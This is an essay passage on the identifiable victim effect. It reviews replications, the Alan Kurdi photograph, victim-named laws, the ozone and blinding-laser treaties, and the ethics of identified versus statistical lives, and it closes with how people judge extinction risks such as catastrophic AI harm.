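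Language models show the effect more strongly than people do. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) had sixteen models allocate up to $5 to various appeals, in 51,955 trials run during March and April 2026. The average effect was d = 0.22, about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people. It was as large as 1.56 in models trained to follow instructions, while some models specialised for reasoning gave more to the statistical victims, with a d as low as −0.85. Telling models to think step by step nearly tripled the effect, from 0.15 to 0.41, whereas Small and colleagues' theory holds that deliberation weakens it in people. Models learn from human writing, which includes many charity appeals built around one child, so these results may reflect how people write about victims and are not evidence of how people give.

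### What survives

The four effects and the singularity effect have held up to different degrees when retested. The estimates below are rough judgements about ordinary written appeals for small sums.

| Claim | Best evidence from retests | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim effect | No difference in the letters to past donors or the registered report | d between 0 and 0.1 |
| Singularity effect | Absent in Majumder and colleagues' much larger sample | No good evidence that it exists |
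| Compassion fade | Mixed when donors see one appeal, often reversed when they compare | d of 0.2 at most, and only for appeals seen alone |
| Scope insensitivity | Eight sick children drew about the same offers as one | Well supported for appeals seen alone |
| Psychophysical numbing | Ziano and colleagues reproduced it for water planes and found the reverse for aid programmes | Real in some scenarios |

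If gifts have a standard deviation of $2, a d of 0.1 corresponds to a 20-cent increase in the average gift, and the corrected correlation estimate of 0.002 to an increase of less than one cent. The original Rokia letter raised an extra $1.66.

Scope insensitivity has the best support, including from a failed replication by Majumder and colleagues, whose participants offered no more to save eight lives than to save one. The drug cost the same in both cases, so a given sum would have done far more good for the group. The $5 limit may have somewhat reduced the differences between answers, but most participants offered less than the limit. People therefore seem to neglect numbers more reliably than they give extra to one identified person.

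A single person can still be useful in an appeal, though for a different reason. In "unit asking", a charity first asks donors what they would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. Bekkers and colleagues count this among the tactics that replicate, and it raised willingness to donate in most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking*. The technique does not depend on the child's name or face. It may work because donors who have just decided what to give for one child find it harder to offer the same amount for the whole group.

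The retests remove most of the support for the psychological explanation of Keck and Sikkink's pattern. For that explanation to hold, known victims would have to make a large difference to how much support a cause receives, and a gap of a few cents in small gifts is much too small. Keck and Sikkink could still be right that campaigns against bodily harm do well, but there would have to be another reason, perhaps the short causal chain or the shared norm against hurting the innocent. The retests also weaken the assumption that a cause without known victims starts at a serious disadvantage, at least in raising money. Causes that appeal to the public mainly by citing the number of people at risk have a better-documented problem, because people who see only that number tend to give about the same amount however large it is.

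## Whether sympathy for a victim changes opinion and law

The retests did not cover victims as famous as Jessica McClure, or what happens when a moved public expects its government to act.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a small boat carrying refugees from Turkey to Greece capsized. Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned with his mother and brother. A photograph of his body, face down on a Turkish beach, reached more than 20 million people on social media and was on front pages around the world the next day. By then the war in Syria had killed at least 250,000 people.

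Pacific Standard's *A War, a Boy on a Beach* describes research in which Slovic and several colleagues measured the response to the photograph. Before it appeared, Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" were at about a tenth of the peak they reached in early September. By the end of the month they had fallen well below that peak. The Swedish Red Cross was already collecting for Syrian refugees, and it received over 100 times as many donations a day in the week after the photograph as in the week before. The daily amount given rose 55-fold, from about 34,000 kronor to 1.9 million. It dropped to about 405,000 kronor in the second week, and by the sixth it was statistically indistinguishable from the level before the photograph.

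The average gift must have shrunk by nearly half, because the number of gifts grew faster than the total. The photograph brought in many new donors rather than larger gifts. Some of them kept giving. In September, 1,061 people signed up for monthly donations, compared with 106 in August, and hardly any had cancelled by January.

Other news could have contributed to the surge. On 27 August the Austrian police found 71 dead refugees in an abandoned lorry, and on the night of 4 September Germany and Austria agreed to admit thousands of people stranded in Hungary. But Swedes were giving only 34,000 kronor a day in the week the lorry was found, so 71 anonymous deaths much closer to Sweden had not produced a similar surge.

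The effect on refugee policy is harder to establish. VICE's *Think the Photo of Drowned Migrant Father and Child Will Change Something?* says the public mood at first pushed European leaders to accept more refugees. The British prime minister, David Cameron, said the picture had moved him deeply, and within days promised to take 20,000 Syrians over five years. Canada, where the Kurdi family had hoped to settle, was in the middle of an election campaign. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* traces the country's resettlement of some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years to the photograph. It also cites a survey of Canadians who privately sponsored refugees, in which 83 per cent said the boy's death had influenced their decision at least somewhat.

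Germany made its best-known decision, to stop sending Syrians back to the European country they had first entered, on 25 August, a week before the photograph. Sweden, whose citizens had given so much, introduced border checks in November 2015 and announced that it would cut refugees' rights to the minimum that European law allowed. *Refugees welcome?* describes a period in which public solidarity surged while the European Union and most of its members chose to keep refugees out. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that when 700 people drowned in May 2016, there was much less news coverage and politicians showed no comparable compassion.

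Slovic and his colleagues think the sympathy faded partly because people had so few ways to act on it. They could give to the Red Cross, but they had no simple way to end the war. Canada fits this explanation quite well, since it already had a scheme that let groups of private citizens bring in a refugee family, and it had an election in which parties could compete over how many refugees to admit.

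### A month of warmer opinion

In *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration*, Heizler and Israeli (2021) used interviews from the European Social Survey, a large study of public attitudes, which was running in Portugal for most of 2015. This let them compare people interviewed shortly before the boy's death with people interviewed shortly after it. They did the same for a week in April when about 1,200 people drowned in two sinkings in the Mediterranean. Opposition to immigration fell after the boy's death but not after the 1,200 deaths. The drop lasted a little over a month.

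A follow-up, *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?* (Heizler and Israeli, 2024), compared 231 interviews from the twelve weeks before the drowning with 251 from the month after it. Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, about the difference that seven more years of education would predict. People in that group also minded less about having an immigrant as a boss or an in-law. But they were no less likely to think that immigrants took jobs, made crime worse or undermined Portuguese culture, and the two groups wanted immigrants to have the same skills. The drop in opposition lasted only a month, perhaps because people's beliefs about the effects of immigration had not changed.

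The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.43. Only about 40 of the interviews took place in the first half of September, when the photograph was freshest. The comparison with April also doesn't isolate the effect of identifying a victim, because the April sinkings produced no comparable picture, and a photograph of an unnamed child might have had the same effect as one of Alan Kurdi. Selection is another problem, since researchers study this photograph because it became famous. Pictures of other drowned children drew little notice, and a study of those would presumably find no effect.

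Heizler and Israeli summarise another experiment that suggests how the sympathy faded. In September, seeing the picture made people on both the left and the right more willing to accept refugees. By October, people were interpreting the picture according to their politics.

### Who gets the blame

A moving story can also lead its audience towards the wrong remedy. In the 1980s the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed Americans television reports about social problems. "Episodic" reports followed a particular person or family, while "thematic" reports presented general trends. He cut every shot of an individual poor person from the thematic reports on poverty.

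According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of the results, people who saw thematic reports blamed poverty on failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy, while people who saw reports about particular poor people were more inclined to hold the poor themselves responsible. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that telling single stories on television hides the connection between national problems and what politicians do about them. President Reagan had feared the opposite, and complained when the networks interviewed "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job. If Iyengar was right, those interviews would have helped Reagan, and a campaign built around one victim could raise donations while taking pressure off the government.

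*Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) gives several reasons for caution about Iyengar's findings. Iyengar used real news reports, so his episodic and thematic versions differed in much more than whether they showed an individual. The results also varied from issue to issue. The evidence that blaming individuals makes people less supportive of government action was mostly correlational.

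In their own test, Ostfeld and Mutz gave 742 white Americans a news story about immigrants who faced deportation to a military dictatorship, with a photograph of the group at lunch. By changing only a few words, they told half of the readers that these were "the Lina family", while the others read about an unnamed crowd. They also varied how similar the immigrants seemed to the readers. In one version the immigrants had light skin and were eating buffalo wings at Roy's Diner. In the other they had dark skin, ate spicy goat meat and chatted in their own language.

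On average, naming the immigrant family in the story made no significant difference to readers' opinions about immigration policy. Readers were more favourable if the immigrants seemed like themselves, but similarity hardly mattered unless the story named the family. This pattern was just short of significance on the usual two-sided test, but was significant after adjusting for party and education. Readers also blamed the immigrants less for their situation when the story named them, the reverse of Iyengar's finding.

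Later research on news stories has produced mixed results. Boukes et al. (2015), in *Political news with a personal touch*, found that a personal story on television made viewers hold the government more responsible for a problem, and so less willing to cut spending on it. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, followed 3,270 Dutch people during the economic crisis. Those who had seen more personal stories put less blame on individual citizens. They also put less blame on politicians, though mainly if they were on the economic right. In Geise and Maubach's experiment with 143 people, viewers shown single cases of animal mistreatment blamed both individuals and politicians more.

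*Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008) may help to explain the disagreement. Participants read a newspaper column against mandatory minimum prison sentences, which either made a general argument or told the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence. The story aroused more sympathy and pity, and people who felt these emotions were more opposed to the sentences. But apart from this emotional effect, the general argument was more persuasive. The balance between these two effects could easily differ between poverty, prisons and animals.

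Identifying a single victim can reduce help if people hold that victim responsible for their situation. *Someone to blame* (2011) reported this effect in five studies, some with real donations. The reduction was largest among people who strongly believed that others generally get what they deserve. Iyengar's viewers may have reacted to the poor in a similar way. People don't blame a child on a beach, but a campaign for prisoners, drug users or adult migrants might do better if it doesn't feature an individual. A story is also less likely to backfire if it shows who caused the harm, which is another reason to use the short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink observed in successful campaigns.

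### Laws named after victims

American legislatures often name a law after a person whose death or injury prompted it. The best known is Megan's Law. In 1994 a neighbour with two earlier convictions for sexual assault murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Her mother said Megan would be alive if the family had known about his record. A petition spread quickly. The speaker of the state assembly, who was running for the US Senate, declared a legislative emergency and sent the bills to the floor without the usual committee debate. As Blackman (2011) recounts, both houses approved them unanimously, and the governor signed the law three months and two days after the murder.

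Surveys suggest that identifying a victim can increase voters' support for a law. *Driving Public Support* (2022) asked 1,000 American adults about a bill to punish people who use their phones while driving. Some read that the bill was a response to recent accidents. Others read about a pedestrian killed by a distracted driver, and the bill was named after the victim. The name and story raised the odds of strong support by 61 per cent, roughly equivalent to strong support rising from 39 to 51 per cent of respondents. The increase came mainly from bills named after black victims, perhaps because the survey took place in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests.

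*Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (UTEP, 2026) describes three experiments with more than 670 participants by the psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues. They found that the extra support for such laws came more from the story than from the name, and that sympathy played a large part.

These results look much stronger than those from the retests of donations. One likely reason is that approving a bill in a survey doesn't cost money, as a donation does. Another is that readers who learn how a driver killed someone also learn what the bill is for. Neither set of experiments shows that an account of an identified victim would have more effect than an equally clear account of an anonymous one.

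Legislators may use a victim to win support for a law more often than a victim prompts them to propose one. In *What's in a Name?*, Fanarraga (2020) examined 47 federal laws, enacted between 1990 and 2019, that were named after a total of 63 victims. Victims or their families had campaigned in 71 per cent of cases, but Fanarraga concludes that lawmakers mostly used the names to pass measures they already wanted. According to *Driving Public Support*, more than half of the laws had first failed as bills without a victim's name. This does not by itself show that the names helped, because most bills in Congress fail and sponsors routinely try again. A proper test would compare named and unnamed bills on the same subjects, including named bills that failed. For example, Oklahoma legislators have repeatedly proposed a law on phone use in school zones, named after a teacher killed by a distracted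 driver, but as of 2021 it had not passed the state senate.

Acting quickly has drawbacks when legislators design the remedy around one case. Megan's Law would have told her parents about this neighbour, but a register covers only people with previous convictions. A research review that Fanarraga cites found no evidence that the law reduces repeat sexual assaults. Of the 47 laws, 30 per cent changed criminal punishments, and all of those made them harsher. *Laws Named After Victims* (Welty, 2011) reports similar criticism of California's "three strikes" law, which followed the murder of twelve-year-old Polly Klaas.

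Passing a law can also satisfy the public before anything has changed. After a driver on parole killed a young woman, Tennessee's legislature unanimously adopted Amelia's Law, which requires people convicted of certain offences to wear a device that detects alcohol through the skin. ScienceBlog reports that a year later nobody was enforcing it because the departments responsible did not have the devices. Roll Call's *Putting a Face on a Bill* (2011) describes how Congress created a national database of missing adults in 2000 under Kristen's Act, named after a missing eighteen-year-old, and let the authorisation lapse ten years later.

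Not all laws named after victims are drafted hastily or narrowly, though. Danny Keysar was sixteen months old when a portable crib collapsed and strangled him at his childcare centre in 1998. The manufacturer had recalled the crib five years earlier, but nobody at the centre knew. The law named after him passed ten years after his death, in 2008. It addresses a general failure that his death exposed by making companies provide registration cards with products for small children, so that they can contact the owners directly about recalls.

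### Two treaties without known victims

Laws like these show that a known victim can help to change the law, but two international treaties show that one isn't necessary. Because both treaties succeeded, we can't learn from them everything that a treaty needs, but we can compare the harm they prevented with the other reasons governments had to agree.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that, without controls, Americans then alive or born before 2075 would suffer more than 150 million extra skin cancers and about three million deaths from them. Nearly all of these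 victims were statistical. Many were not yet born, and even after someone developed skin cancer, no doctor could say that CFCs had caused it.

The harm was still easy to imagine. Most adults knew what skin cancer was, and President Reagan had growths removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the term "ozone hole" made the problem easy to picture. When newspapers reported in 1987 that the US interior secretary preferred protection with hats and sunglasses to a treaty, environmentalists ridiculed him. But people who worry about their own skin are acting from self-interest rather than sympathy for strangers.

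Governments also had unusually good practical reasons to sign. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had switched to other propellants cheaply. Substitutes for refrigeration were not ready in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop them within about five years if regulation created a market. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. About 150 scientists had taken part in an international assessment and broadly agreed that continued growth in CFC use would thin the ozone layer. They had not yet agreed on what caused the hole, and the decisive measurements came out two weeks after the signing. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990, when the evidence was firmer and substitutes were closer, governments agreed to a complete phase-out.

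Climate change is roughly comparable to ozone depletion. Its victims were also mostly statistical and in the future, an international scientific panel had assessed the evidence, and people could imagine floods and deadly heat. But in the 1990s, replacing coal and oil would have cost far more than replacing CFCs. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and global emissions kept rising. Skin cancer also felt closer to voters in rich countries than a flood decades away, but the difference in cost is so large that it probably explains most of the difference in results.

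The ban on blinding lasers is a purer case, because the weapons had no victims in war. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye specialists, soldiers and lawyers, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. That September the US Defense Department gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October, governments adopted a protocol that forbids their use and transfer.

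Campaigners relied heavily on the horror of being blinded. The injury had no cure, and a blinded soldier might depend on others for life. People could understand that without meeting a victim, since every country already had blind people and many had blind veterans. But the severity of the injury cannot be the whole explanation, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill one another, and most people would consider death worse than blindness.

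Armies also had little to lose, because the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They can still use lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. Countries with pilots who were expensive to train had good reason to want a ban, since blinding weapons could have been small and cheap enough to spread, and a Chinese company was already advertising one.

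Unlike blinding lasers, napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns, had a well-known victim. In 1972 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked and badly burned from an attack in Vietnam. Yet governments restricted napalm less than they restricted blinding lasers. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, part of the same convention as the laser ban, only restricts attacks that endanger civilians. Armies had found napalm useful, and the protocol still allows them to use it against enemy soldiers. Two weapons are too few to prove a general rule, but in this case military value is a better guide to what governments would give up than the horror of the injury or the fame of the victim.

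## Whether favouring a known victim is a mistake

The photograph of Alan Kurdi moved Swedes to give as the earlier deaths in Syria had not. Campaigners make use of this uneven response, while reformers want donors and governments to correct it, arguing that the earlier deaths mattered just as much. Some philosophers reply that the uneven response is partly justified, because a person who will certainly die without help may have a stronger claim than any one of many people who each face a small risk.

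### Spending the same money on rescue or prevention

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 for correcting the preference for known victims, in a dispute over whether to spend limited HIV funds on treating patients or preventing infections. The philosopher Johann Frick, who disagrees with them, summarises their argument in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*: all lives have equal worth, so there is no good moral reason to favour identified patients if prevention would save more people. Statistical victims are real people too. Project Syndicate's *Economizing Life and Death* points out that anyone who has sat at a deathbed may well have sat at the deathbed of a "statistical life".

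Suppose a health service has $700,000, roughly what Americans sent to Jessica McClure's family. It can spend the money on an operation that is sure to save one child who will otherwise die, or on vaccinating 10,000 children, which would cut each child's risk of death from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent. About 50 of the 10,000 would die without the vaccine and about 30 with it, so the vaccination programme would save about 20 lives, at $35,000 each. Bad luck is unlikely to make the programme save fewer lives than the operation. If the children's risks are independent and the estimates are right, the programme has about a 99 per cent chance of saving more than ten.

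To defend the operation, the health service would have to value the known child about twenty times as highly as each of the others. The figures are invented, but Jenni and Loewenstein thought resources like those used to rescue Jessica could save hundreds of children through preventive care.

The example assumes a fixed budget. In the HIV dispute, MSF's *Costing AIDS prevention alone simplistic* rejected that assumption, because prices and funds can change and treating patients also helps prevention. Donors moved by Jessica's rescue would presumably not have sent $700,000 to vaccination clinics instead. But a government dividing a health budget has to choose, and private gifts may also compete with each other, as Lesner and Rasmussen's study of fundraising letters suggested.

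In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016) blames empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight. It makes people kinder to whomever it falls on, but it is easily misdirected and is insensitive to the number of people in need. He describes an experiment by Dan Batson about Sheri Summers, a dying girl low on a waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Most people refused to move her ahead of children who had waited longer or were in greater need. When Batson asked others to imagine her feelings, they were more willing to move her ahead of children whose feelings they had not been asked to imagine.

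Empathy can also end a useful policy. Bloom imagines a vaccination programme in New York that saves many children but makes one girl fatally ill. He thinks officials would probably close it because people can feel for her family but not for the children who would have died without it. He would rely instead on compassion, "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). He accepts that reason alone moves nobody to act, but thinks compassion, guilt and concern for one's reputation can motivate people.

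Bloom relied partly on experiments in which people cared more about one individual than about eight, but Majumder and colleagues did not replicate that result when they retested it. Bloom's argument does not depend on it, because people also neglect numbers when their concern fails to rise in proportion to the number of victims, which is known as scope insensitivity.

### One certain death against two expected deaths

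Officials who try to set priorities by cost-effectiveness meet resistance. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* describes how Oregon ranked medical services this way and then had to reorder the list. Policymakers and the public wanted potentially life-saving treatments, such as appendectomies, to come before more cost-effective ones. In 1986, the medical ethicist Jonsen named this urge to save people in imminent danger the "rule of rescue". He considered it morally important, but worried that it was becoming a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational".

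*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) brings together scholars who disagree about whether favouring a known victim is justified. A simple case shows how their positions differ. A hospital can either save one patient who will otherwise die, or fully protect 1,000 people who each have a 0.2 per cent risk of dying from an infection.

| If the hospital does not help them | The one patient | The 1,000 others |
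|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for each person | 100% | 0.2% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Strongest individual claim, if certain death counts as 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 100% | 86% |
| Chance that two or more die | 0% | 59% |

An official who counts expected deaths would protect the thousand, but Frick would treat the single patient. He starts from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if one could justify it to everyone. Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time and don't add them together, so they would save one woman's life rather than cure any number of headaches. When outcomes are uncertain, Frick judges each claim by the person's prospects. Someone with a 0.2 per cent risk of death has a claim 0.2 per cent as strong as that of someone sure to die, so the single patient's claim is 500 times as strong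 as anyone else's.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the appeal of this view before rejecting it. In its example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Parents thinking only of their own child would probably all choose the riskier vaccine. About 1,000 children would die, but the doctors could tell each family that they had done what was best for its child, given what anyone knew at the time. A rule that considered only how the worst-off child ends up would require the doctors to use the first vaccine and paralyse a leg of every child.

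In *Risking Life and Limb*, a chapter in the same collection, Otsuka argues that the relevant probability is the chance that someone, whoever it is, will suffer the harm. On his view, not knowing who the victims are does not weaken the case for preventing the greater expected harm, so his argument favours the thousand.

In the hospital example, someone in the group of 1,000 will probably die, but there is a 14 per cent chance that everyone survives. There is also a 27 per cent chance that exactly one person dies, so there is a 41 per cent chance that treating the single patient will save at least as many lives as are lost in the group. Rüger makes a similar calculation about a mine rescue and concludes that people who reject Frick's reasoning need not always oppose a rescue.

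Suppose instead that exactly two of the thousand carry a gene that makes the infection fatal, but nobody knows which two. As far as anyone can tell, each person's risk is still 0.2 per cent, so Frick would still treat the single patient. If a blood test then identified the carriers, each would have a claim as strong as the patient's. Scanlon allows the number of people to decide between equal claims, so the hospital's duty would switch to saving the two carriers, even though they had been in danger all along. Rüger makes this objection using a case in which a vaccine is sure to fail for 1,000 children whose test results the doctors have lost.

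In another of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, Frick would protect that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Provided the disfigurement is bad enough, all 26 then have better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box. Frick would have to let that person die to spare the others a much lesser injury, which is the kind of result contractualists hoped to avoid by refusing to add up minor harms such as headaches.

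Frick limits his defence. In his example, rescuing a trapped miner called Jones competes with safety measures that would cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. He would save Jones, even though two more of the others would be expected to die. With 1,000 other miners, the expected extra deaths rise to 20, and Frick concedes that at some such number the loss of life must outweigh Jones's claim. The $700,000 vaccination programme would also save about 20 people, so even Frick might not fund the operation. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) similarly concludes that judging by prospects identifies important considerations but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

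Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, doubts that prospects are still needed if considerations of well-being can settle the hard cases. Someone who judged by prospects alone would save one known man rather than 800 people to be picked by lottery from eight million New Yorkers. Francis also describes a case that is awkward for Frick's critics. We can either save 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die, or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers die together. The expected deaths are 100 in Texas and 800 in New York. But probably nobody in New York will die, so many philosophers who count the chance of harm to someone would join Frick in saving the Texans. Francis would protect New York, and notes that governments face similar choices between medical care now and preparation for a pandemic or nuclear war.

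None of these arguments justifies favouring a victim because of a name or a photograph. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) gives the example of an injured person in a wrecked car on a particular corner, and we need not know the person's name. Frick bases the special claim on the near-certainty of death, so an anonymous patient who is equally sure to die has the same claim. All eight of Kogut and Ritov's sick children would have died without the drug, so his reasoning does not justify donors' preference for one photographed child.

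*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* also denies that being identifiable matters morally, and repeats the question of why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim. Jenni and Loewenstein had similarly objected that a policy of favouring familiar victims would let media coverage decide who gets aid. The philosophical defence therefore applies to some expensive rescues, but to little of what a charity does when it builds an appeal around one child.

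### Whether empathy makes people less impartial

Bloom's argument suggests that people who help strangers impartially would be motivated more by reasoning than by empathy. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, studied two groups who make unusual sacrifices to help strangers in this way. They recruited 119 effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with what it gives, and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. They compared both groups with 176 members of the public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the public 3.7 per cent.

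The effective altruists scored higher than the public on several tests of reasoning, and the organ donors scored higher on most measures of empathy. Law and colleagues estimated how well each trait predicted helping after adjusting for the other. Among effective altruists and organ donors, both traits predicted more support for effective causes when participants divided money between effective and ineffective ones. Among the public, people with more empathy had more impartial attitudes towards strangers, and better reasoners approved more of someone who helped a distant stranger rather than a person close by because it did more good. The combined empathy score did not significantly predict less of any kind of helping. Better reasoners among the effective altruists and the public gave away a smaller share of their income, perhaps because they thought harder about what else the money could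 do.

Because the researchers only measured these traits and did not try to change them, the study cannot show that more empathy would make anyone more impartial. The sample of organ donors was also small. The empathy score combined concern for others, awareness of one's own feelings and a lack of psychopathic traits. Bloom could therefore welcome most of the findings, since concern for others is closer to what he calls compassion than to feeling another person's pain. The results are still evidence against the idea that warm-hearted people are the main obstacle to helping statistical victims.

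### Showing a real person to the public

An appeal may wrong the person it shows even if the donor is right to help. A family that depends on a charity for food may feel unable to refuse a photographer. A seven-year-old can't judge what it will mean for strangers to know her as "desperately poor", and Alan Kurdi could not consent at all. Consent means more if the charity has already helped the person and explains how widely a picture may spread.

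A person can also agree to a picture that demeans them. Lee and Feeley found the identifiable victim effect mainly for poor children who bore little responsibility for their need, which gives charities a reason to make people look helpless. Researchers at the University of Queensland published an experiment in 2026 on what imagery potential donors consider ethical, but the people in the pictures may judge the images differently.

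A ban on showing victims would hinder those who want the public to hear them. A mother who campaigns for a law named after her child, for example, has chosen to use the story that way. Many people would also accept some loss of privacy if it saved lives. The retests weaken this second argument, because a photograph that adds a few cents to the average gift is unlikely to save many lives.

Appeals can encourage people to create victims. Bloom repeats Linda Polman's account of warlords in Sierra Leone who said they cut off children's limbs because atrocities brought in foreign aid groups, which they could tax. Stories about victims can also build support for war. In an experiment by Bloom and his colleagues, participants read about an imaginary atrocity against journalists in Egypt or Kenya, and those who felt more empathy wanted a more aggressive American response.

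An accurate story can still mislead an audience that takes it as typical. Willie Horton, a Massachusetts prisoner, committed rape and assault while on temporary release. The state ended the programme, and the case hurt Governor Michael Dukakis in the presidential election he lost to George Bush. According to Bloom, analyses even at the time suggested that the programme had reduced assaults, rapes and murders overall. He also puts mass shootings at about 0.1 per cent of American homicides, so a campaign that showed only school shootings would give a false picture of how most homicide victims die.

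Campaigners can answer that no single person is typical, and that a number alone can also mislead, since people respond to it almost regardless of its size. Campaigners could include how common such cases are alongside the story, although Lee-Robbins and Adar's videos suggest that this may cost them money.

A case also needs to be typical only in the way that matters for the remedy. Danny Keysar's death showed that product recalls could fail to reach users, even if such deaths were rare. Horton's crimes could not show whether temporary release made prisoners more or less dangerous overall, which was what voters needed to know.

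## Victims who are unknown, in the future, or everyone

Danny Keysar's death exposed a fault that Congress could then correct, but campaigners against catastrophic AI harm have no such death to point to. The victims they warn about differ from a child in a charity appeal in five ways. Nobody can name them, nobody knows which people they will be, and their deaths are only probable. Many may not have been born yet, and in the worst case they include everyone who hears the appeal. Some of these differences may not be disadvantages.

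### How the victims differ

The lack of a named victim probably matters least, though researchers have studied it the most. In the retests, the advantage of an identified victim was a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Governments also banned blinding lasers before the weapons had hurt anyone in war.

Whether the victims have been determined yet may not matter much either. Small and Loewenstein found that people gave more once somebody had chosen the recipient, but Vu and colleagues found no such advantage in a much larger experiment. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so its victims are already determined, and they make up 100 per cent of the group at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants cared more about saving a large share of a group, so the size of the disaster could even help the cause. But the effect may depend on the wording. If a safety rule cuts the chance of extinction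 from 5 to 4 per cent, campaigners can describe it as protecting all of humanity or as removing one percentage point of risk. Either way, with eight billion people alive, the rule saves 80 million lives on average.

There is less evidence about probability. Jenni and Loewenstein compared exactly ten deaths with about ten, which is very different from a small chance of eight billion deaths. Extinction is also all or nothing, as in Francis's case of the New Yorkers who would all die together. The donation experiments do not show whether people treat such a danger like many separate risks.

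Those experiments are no guide to victims who are unborn or who include the donor, because every recipient was alive and donors were in no danger from the hunger or illness they read about. The ozone treaty is a closer comparison, since it protected both future generations and the voters themselves, but one treaty cannot show which of these concerns mattered.

### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought killing the last 1 per cent would make a greater difference than killing the first 99, because it would also end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

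*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested that prediction in a project with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and the University of Oxford's students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Most people ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

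| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A long and extremely good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Each percentage is based on the answers of between 144 and 221 people. All the changes in wording raised the share significantly, except the sterilisation version among Americans, where the rise fell just short of significance. Among Oxford students, the version describing a very good future raised the share from 37 to 77 per cent. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the standard version found extinction uniquely bad.

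Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for those who die. That would explain why people were more likely to see extinction as a special loss when the species was the zebra. It also suggests a difficulty for campaigners, since a vivid picture of the victims could draw attention to the immediate deaths and away from what distinguishes extinction from other disasters.

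The majority's answer is not evidence of scope insensitivity, because people with and without it should both give that answer. Going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead adds four times as many deaths as going from 80 to 100 per cent, so a person who counts every present death equally, and thinks only about present deaths, should judge the first step worse. A person who is numb to large numbers should too. If badness grows with the square root of deaths, for example, the first step is about eight and a half times as bad as the second.

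Parfit's view differs because of the weight he gives to future lives. Let F be the number of people who would live later if humanity survived, and w the value of one such life compared with a present one. With eight billion people alive, killing the first 80 per cent causes 6.4 billion deaths and killing the last 20 per cent causes 1.6 billion. Extinction is uniquely bad if 1.6 billion + wF is greater than 6.4 billion, which means wF must be greater than 4.8 billion. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that F is at least 10^16. With that figure, extinction is uniquely bad if a future life counts for more than about one two-millionth of a present one. Most participants behaved as if they gave future lives even less weight than that, or had not thought of them.

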